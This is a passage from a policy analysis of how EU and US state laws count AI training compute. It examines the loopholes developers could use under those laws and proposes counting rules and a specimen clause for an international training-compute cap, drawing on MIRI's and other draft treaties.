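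The EU and the states treat **starting from open weights** differently. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 4 × 10^25 of its own. The resulting model, at 1.2 × 10^26, is a frontier model in California and New York, but the company probably isn't a frontier developer because it has used less than half the threshold itself. Connecticut's wording supports this result even more clearly, because it refers to the compute that the person "uses, or intends to use". In the EU, the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, because its added compute is half of the original model's and the limit is a third. Several independent companies could still each stay below that limit.

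**Distillation** helps a company most if it never releases the teacher model. For example, it could train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and sell a student model trained with 5 × 10^25. Neither model would need a public transparency report in California or New York, because the teacher wouldn't be deployed and the student would be below the threshold. New York's original RAISE Act might have covered the student, but legislators removed the distillation clause. The company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. If its revenue were high enough, it would also have to publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use.

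This student's own training compute would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold. A much smaller student might fall below the threshold, but the Commission could treat it as a version of its teacher or designate it because of its capabilities.

**Publishing synthetic data** reduces the compute total only under EU law. A company that just wanted to stay below the threshold would usually prefer to generate less data than to share it with competitors.

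**Using more compute at run time** can make up for less training, but it adds computation to every answer. Suppose a developer cuts training from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25, a reduction of 2.1 × 10^25, and has a model with 100 billion active parameters write 10,000 extra tokens per answer. Those tokens would add 2 × 10^15 operations per answer, offsetting the reduction after about ten billion answers. At a billion answers a day, that would take under two weeks.

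### Has any developer done this?

There is no clear public evidence that a developer has relocated training, split a run or stopped early to avoid a compute threshold. Such evidence would be hard to find, because developers below the thresholds don't have to disclose how much compute they used.

With accurate compute figures, researchers could look for bunching, which means unusually many models just below a threshold and few just above it. Economists use this test to study how people respond to tax thresholds. But outside estimates of training compute are too rough for it. Nesov, for example, revised an estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models by a factor of four.

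Developers' disclosures don't suggest that models are bunching just below the threshold. According to Kaplan, many of the 2026 Claude models were trained with well under 10^26 operations. A company trying only to avoid the American laws would have had no reason to stop so far below the threshold. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states, according to Crowell & Moring. That suggests it expected to comply, although a company can publicly support a law and still avoid parts of it.

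Developers have withheld models from the EU. For example, Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people or companies based there. This is weak evidence that Meta was avoiding the compute threshold, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, and Meta was also in a dispute with European regulators over training on users' personal data. The licence still let people in the EU use other companies' products that contained the models, so it might not have been clear enough to count as an exclusion under the Commission's later guidelines.

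Companies also have ordinary engineering or business reasons to use most of these methods. Distilled models are cheaper to run, and longer reasoning improves answers. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, starting from open weights trained with 8 × 10^25 operations saves $80 million, so many companies would do it even if there were no threshold. Dividing one run between sister companies is more suspicious, because moving a half-trained model between them has no obvious technical benefit. A late cut that brings a planned total from just above a threshold to just below it is also more suspicious, though the company may have run out of money or found that the model had stopped improving.

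The compute tests don't depend on why a developer chose one method over another. New York's act has no general anti-avoidance clause like those in many tax laws, which let officials disregard arrangements made mainly to escape a tax. A regulator there could challenge how a company counted its operations or whether it had acted in concert with another, but couldn't treat a true total of 9.9 × 10^25 as 10^26 just because the company chose that total to avoid the law.

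## Which features would carry over to an international cap on training compute?

None of the laws compared so far limits how much compute a developer may use. A training-compute cap would forbid training above a set amount, and an international one would require states to enforce it against their own companies and laboratories. No such cap exists, though researchers have published several drafts.

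### From a trigger to a prohibition

Counting mistakes have more serious consequences under a cap. If the invented model from the earlier comparison were a hundredth of its size, its parameter updates would use 9.6 × 10^23 operations, and counting its rollouts would raise the total to 1.04 × 10^24. If 10^24 were a threshold like California's, that difference would determine whether the developer had to publish a transparency report, but if it were a cap, the difference would determine whether the training was legal. Overcounting would stop a project that the cap was meant to permit, and undercounting would let a developer build a model that other states had agreed nobody should build.

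A cap needs clearer counting rules than a threshold does, because the consequences of a breach could be severe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states could respond to credible evidence of illegal AI development with sanctions, cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A disagreement over 8% of a compute total shouldn't be able to lead to any of these.

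A cap would also change why developers stop just below the threshold. A company that wants to use 3 × 10^26 operations has little reason to stop at 10^26 just to avoid publishing a report. Under a cap it would have to stop, and so would every other developer that wanted more compute. Many models would have totals just below the limit, which wouldn't be suspicious in itself. But any compute that didn't count toward the cap would become very valuable, because using it would be one of the few legal ways to get ahead of a competitor.

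*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to make a model more capable while saving training compute: extensive fine-tuning, reusing existing models (through distillation, for example), expanding a trained model, and using more compute at run time. The paper discusses the AI Act and the since-revoked Executive Order 14110, under which these methods could spare a developer some duties. Under a cap, every developer at the limit would have a reason to use all four.

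The third change concerns proof of compliance. A domestic regulator can demand records from a company and fine it for lying. Under a treaty, the government supplying the records might itself be hiding a training run, so the United States and China would each want evidence that didn't depend on the other government's word.

Scher and colleagues therefore devote much of their draft to chips. States would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't verify how the chips were used, the chips would have to be switched off.

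The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. Every member of an executive council would have to consent to an inspection of a suspected site. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it.

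### What the drafts would count

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft sets three limits:

- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop large modifications to models that existed before the agreement.
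- It requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

The main limit in MIRI's example international agreement is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many of their weights are public and can't be recalled.

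The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, so generating rollouts probably counts. Generating ordinary synthetic data probably doesn't, because it doesn't change any parameters. The earlier training of a distillation teacher probably doesn't count toward the student's run either. The definition is close to the one in the US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, which never took effect, and it leaves a similar gap. The limits apply to each run, and no clause requires adding successive runs together.

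The post-training limit is also hard to apply to new models. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. The total is well below 10^24, but the reinforcement learning exceeds the post-training limit as written. Scher and colleagues apparently didn't intend this, since the commentary explains the lower limit as a rule for older models.

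MIRI's draft borrows almost nothing from domestic law on how to count compute. Scher and colleagues adapted their definition of AI from a US Senate whistleblower bill, and they cite the EU's AI Act only for its whistleblower protections. Their precedents for numerical limits come from arms control, including the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, and a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The closest link to the domestic laws is indirect, since MIRI adapted its reasons for using compute from the study by Erben and colleagues. MIRI also accepts that the method for counting FLOP still needs a more precise definition.

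*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a companion to MIRI's draft, with the same limits but a different governing body. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes 10^24 FLOP, but refers only to "the compute required to develop" a system and doesn't say how to calculate it. It would prohibit states from training, possessing or using models above the limit.

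Aguirre (2025), in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much higher limit of 10^27 FLOP and a much broader count. He would count every computation that could have changed the finished model, including those used to produce its data and any models that generated that data, back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. Training a distillation teacher therefore counts in full. He also proposes a limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a model, which none of the domestic laws has.

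| Draft | Limit on training a new model | What counts | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Processes that optimise parameters, run by run | A technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | 10^24 FLOP | The same | The director for 30 days, then a majority of a 15-member council |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Not defined | A yearly conference of states, and later an agency |
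| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Everything that could have affected the model, including its teachers' training | An agency, in agreement with the member states |

The limit has to suit what the cap counts as training compute. Under Aguirre's count, a student distilled from a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train starts at 10^26 FLOP, even if its own training is brief. That is below his limit of 10^27. Combined with MIRI's limit of 10^24, the same count would ban every new model distilled from one of today's large models, however small the new model was.

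The 2026 proposals add little on how to count training compute. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, shortens the November 2025 draft, which it presents as an example of such an agreement. Jakub Pachocki's idea of basing limits partly on pre-training loss would avoid some arguments about which operations to count, but states would have to agree on how to measure loss.

### Features worth keeping

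**Cumulative counting** is the feature that MIRI's draft most clearly lacks. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, then does two reinforcement-learning runs of 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP each. No run exceeds its own limit, but the model's total reaches 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would know about all three runs, since each is above 10^22 FLOP, and could refuse to approve the last one. They would have a stronger basis for refusing if the draft also limited the total.

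Smaller runs wouldn't need approval. A developer could train one model in a hundred successive runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each and get close to 10^24 without reporting anything. The limit on chips would slow this. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. But a developer with several small clusters could train the same model on each in turn, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of that size.

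A model's cumulative compute total has to stay with it when its weights pass to someone else. The EU's non-binding guidelines give downstream modifiers a fallback figure to use when they can't find out how much compute training the original model took. A treaty could be stricter and treat any model without a documented history as if it had already reached the limit, so that no one would benefit from losing the records.

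**A general inclusion rule with listed exclusions**, like the European Commission's, would also suit a treaty. Treaties are slow to amend, and a general rule would count newly invented training techniques by default, while a closed list of training stages would leave them out until every state agreed to add them.

An international cap should keep the exclusion for evaluations, because a developer close to the limit would otherwise have to choose between testing a model and improving it. Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would exclude all activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society. That exclusion would be easy to abuse under a cap. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and a developer at the limit would emphasize the safety benefit to get the training excluded.

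It is less clear whether a cap should count the compute used to recompute activations to save memory. Casper and colleagues object to the Frontier Model Forum's advice to leave it out, and counting it would be simpler for inspectors who measured chips directly. But counting it would favour states whose chips have more memory, which could make the rule hard to negotiate. If it were left out, inspectors could confirm the amount from the training code, which MIRI's draft requires states to submit.

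Aguirre's test for failed experiments is similar to the Commission's exemption for lessons learnt by humans. He excludes trial models that people discard using their own judgement. Both tests would allow ordinary research as long as each experiment stayed under the cap, but they would not exempt a search in which an AI system trained thousands of versions and picked the best. That is the right result under a cap, because the developer could otherwise move much of its training into the search.

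**Counting every operation equally**, whatever its precision, works better than the rules in two of the drafts. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this definition excludes most operations in modern training, which use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. If inspectors instead converted by the number of bits, an 8-bit operation would count as a quarter of an operation, and a developer could perform almost 4 × 10^24 of them without exceeding a limit of 10^24.

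Scher and colleagues avoid that discount by counting either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The drawback is that higher-precision operations count for more. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and be illegal. The draft doesn't give a conversion table, so states would have to negotiate one. The European Commission's rule needs no table. A treaty should add the American phrase "integer or floating-point" and Commerce's proposed rule that a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations.

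**Notice before training** would have to become permission. The AI Act's notice can arrive after training has started, which would be too late for a cap. In MIRI's draft, a state would report the code, data and expected compute before a run began, and inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site. Starting without approval would itself be a breach, so nobody would have to prove what a developer intended, as California might have to under SB 53 (in force).

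That procedure would be slow and open to abuse. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^22 costs about $10,000, which university groups around the world can afford, and each would need visits from two foreign governments. Either government could also hold up a competitor's harmless project. The companion draft limits delay by treating 30 days of silence as approval, although the agency could extend the period as often as it liked. Automatic approval is risky under a cap, because an overworked agency could permit a dangerous run by failing to answer. A better way to save time would be to require approval only for larger runs, such as those above 10^23 operations, and only notice for the rest.

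### Features to change or drop

The AI Act's rebuttable presumption should not carry over to a cap. The provider would have to use forecasts to argue, before training, that its model posed no systemic risk, and it would have the support of a government that wanted the model. Each exception would encourage other states to ask for one.

Scher and colleagues' draft reverses the presumption. States must assume that unauthorised development above the limits aims to create superintelligence, and developers have no procedure for disproving it. This is harsh on a company that passes the limit by accident, though a separate rule would soften it in practice. A state that discovers an illegal run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with permission. The draft also allows exceptions for whole categories, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Because these categories are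 agreed in advance, they leave less room for special pleading than claims about a single model.

Revenue and cost tests should not be part of an international cap. The revenue test in California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) would miss a military laboratory, which may have no revenue. A cost test is little better, because governments can lower the measured cost by subsidising chips and electricity. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered a model only if it exceeded both. In a treaty, unexplained spending would be more useful as a reason to inspect a site than as part of the legal test.

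**The EU's 30% margin of error** would make a cap ambiguous exactly where developers would gather. A treaty should make the developer bear the uncertainty. If L is the limit and e the possible error as a share of the estimate, the largest estimate that inspectors should approve is

L / (1 + e)

Under a limit of 10^24, a developer whose compute measurements have an error of 30% would be allowed 7.7 × 10^23. If it could measure to within 5%, it would be allowed 9.5 × 10^23, so measuring more accurately would let it use more compute for training.

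The 1974 nuclear test treaty shows that a limit can lead to disputes when states can't measure what they have limited. Governments estimated the size of each other's explosions from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations based on estimates that some scientists disputed. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better measurements. They had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. A similar understanding would make sense for a cap on training compute, provided a developer had to stop training as soon as it discovered the breach.

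**Self-chosen estimation methods** would let a developer report the lower figure when the hardware and architecture estimates differ. Averaging the two, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would still reward a developer for lowering one of them. A treaty should prescribe both methods and apply the higher result until the developer explains the difference. Casper and colleagues also call for itemised reports, which would let inspectors compare each stage of training with its records.

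**The exclusion of public synthetic data** would be a serious loophole. Suppose a developer uses an existing model with 200 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens, then trains a new model with 10 billion parameters on them:

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the data

6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train the new model

The total is more than four times MIRI's limit. If the developer published the data and the EU's exemption applied, only the second figure would count, so the training would be legal. Under MIRI's definition, the training would probably be legal even if the developer kept the data private.

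The European Commission's reason for the exemption is still partly valid, since nobody can tell which web pages a model generated. A treaty could exempt those pages but still count data generated for training, whether or not it was public. Casper and colleagues would go further than the Commission and exclude the compute used to produce any existing open resource. If that included published weights, a developer could start from an open model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and count none of that compute.

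Counting the compute used to generate data still leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. In the example, the older model may have taken 10^26 FLOP to train, and none of that counts toward the student's total. States could accept this omission or ban most distillation from existing models. MIRI's draft offers a more flexible option. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and states could leave some forms of distillation off it.

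**Letting one regulator update the threshold**, as the EU does, won't work between rival states. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore restore a higher limit by withholding its consent. The companion draft avoids a veto by using a majority vote, but neither country is likely to accept being outvoted on rules for its own AI industry.

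The limit would have to fall quickly to keep the same effect. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, and MIRI notes that more recent data suggests a faster decline. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as a later estimate suggests, a limit of 10^24 would after two years permit a model as capable as one that had originally needed 3.6 × 10^25. MIRI proposes also banning research into better training methods. A treaty without such a ban could schedule the limit to fall every year unless all the states agreed to stop it. A state that wanted a higher limit could then no longer block a reduction by refusing to vote.

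**Leaving it unclear who is responsible for later changes to a model** is tolerable in a disclosure law, where the result may be a missing report. Under a cap, someone must be responsible for stopping the training. MIRI's draft partly solves this by making each state responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction. But suppose a company in one country publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and companies in two other countries each add 9 × 10^22 FLOP in turn. The total is 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, although no state has allowed an illegal run. If compute were counted cumulatively, the last addition would be illegal, and the state where it took place would have to prevent it.

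The EU's one-third test for modifiers would be far too loose for an international cap. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add up to 10^25 FLOP before it counted as a provider. MIRI's limit on post-training is 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times lower. A fixed limit is also better because a relative one would allow the largest changes to the most powerful models. The limit should apply to all later training combined, not to each run separately as in MIRI's draft.

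### The case for a narrower count

A complete definition may be worse than a narrow one that inspectors can check, because only honest states will follow a rule that can't be checked. Aguirre himself argues that limits should be hard and as unambiguous as possible, which is difficult to reconcile with tracing every computation that might have affected a model. Each additional category also gives states more to argue about and lets inspectors ask for more secrets.

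A cap that counted only parameter updates would probably lead developers to move compute into rollouts and synthetic data. Something similar happened after the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing, which Scher and colleagues note left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The treaty ended most testing in the atmosphere, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and continued to develop new weapons.

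Setting a lower limit to allow for the uncounted work wouldn't solve this. In the invented model, rollouts and private synthetic data added about 17% to the compute for updates, so a cap of 8.6 × 10^23 on updates would be equivalent to one of 10^24 on the total. But the 17% figure is for a developer with no reason to shift its compute. If the cap counted only updates, developers would generate more data for each update.

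The strongest argument for a narrow count is that inspectors couldn't easily distinguish generating training data from answering users. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore prevent training on some clusters by fitting slow cables, but those clusters could still generate trillions of tokens of training data.

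Inspectors could count the tokens in the training set, because MIRI's draft gives them access to the data, but they couldn't see how many the developer had discarded. Adding a fixed amount of compute for each generated token in the training set would avoid that problem. This would be less accurate than the Commission's rule on discarded samples, which depends on the developer's own records, but much harder to cheat.

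A broad definition of training compute can be easier to verify than a narrow one. Meters on a training cluster record all the operations its chips perform, so to count only parameter updates, inspectors would have to separate them from everything else. It would be simpler to count everything and subtract only what the developer could show belonged to an agreed exclusion. This keeps the broad definition and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to leave something out.

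### A specimen clause

The following text is an illustration. It doesn't come from any law or published draft, and the figures in brackets are placeholders.

> 1. Each Party shall prevent any training, in its territory or by its companies elsewhere, that would bring a model's cumulative training compute above [10^24] operations.
> 2. Cumulative training compute means all integer and floating-point operations, at any precision, that contribute to the model's capabilities, including those used to produce any weights it reuses. Each operation counts once.
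> 3. Data that a model generated for use in training counts at the rate in the Annex, whether or not the data is public.
> 4. Other operations are excluded only if the Annex lists them and inspectors have verified them.
> 5. Training that would use more than [10^23] operations may begin only after inspectors approve a declared maximum in writing. Both methods in the Annex apply, and the higher result counts.
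> 6. A model that is already above the limit, or has no documented history, may receive at most [10^22] further operations in total.
> 7. The limit falls to [a third] of its previous level each year unless all Parties agree otherwise.

The figure in paragraph 6 is lower than MIRI's because it covers all later training, including training after another party obtains the weights. The clause doesn't limit run-time compute, which would need a separate rule such as Aguirre's.

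| Phrase | Reason |
|---|---|
| "in its territory or by its companies elsewhere" | Two states may answer for the same run, which is safer than neither doing so |
| "would bring ... above" | The addition that crosses the limit is illegal, whoever did the earlier training |
| "integer and floating-point operations, at any precision" | Changing the number format can't lower the total |
| "contribute to the model's capabilities" | New techniques count without an amendment |
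| "Each operation counts once" | Merging two copies of a model doesn't count their shared training twice |
| "generated for use in training" | Web pages of unknown origin and ordinary customer conversations stay out |
| "at the rate in the Annex" | Inspectors can count the tokens in a dataset but not the ones a developer discarded |
| "inspectors have verified them" | Doubtful operations count |
| "a declared maximum" | The developer has to allow for its own measurement error |
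| "the higher result counts" | Choosing a favourable method brings no benefit |
| "has no documented history" | Losing or hiding records brings no benefit |
| "unless all Parties agree otherwise" | One state can't keep the limit high by blocking a decision |
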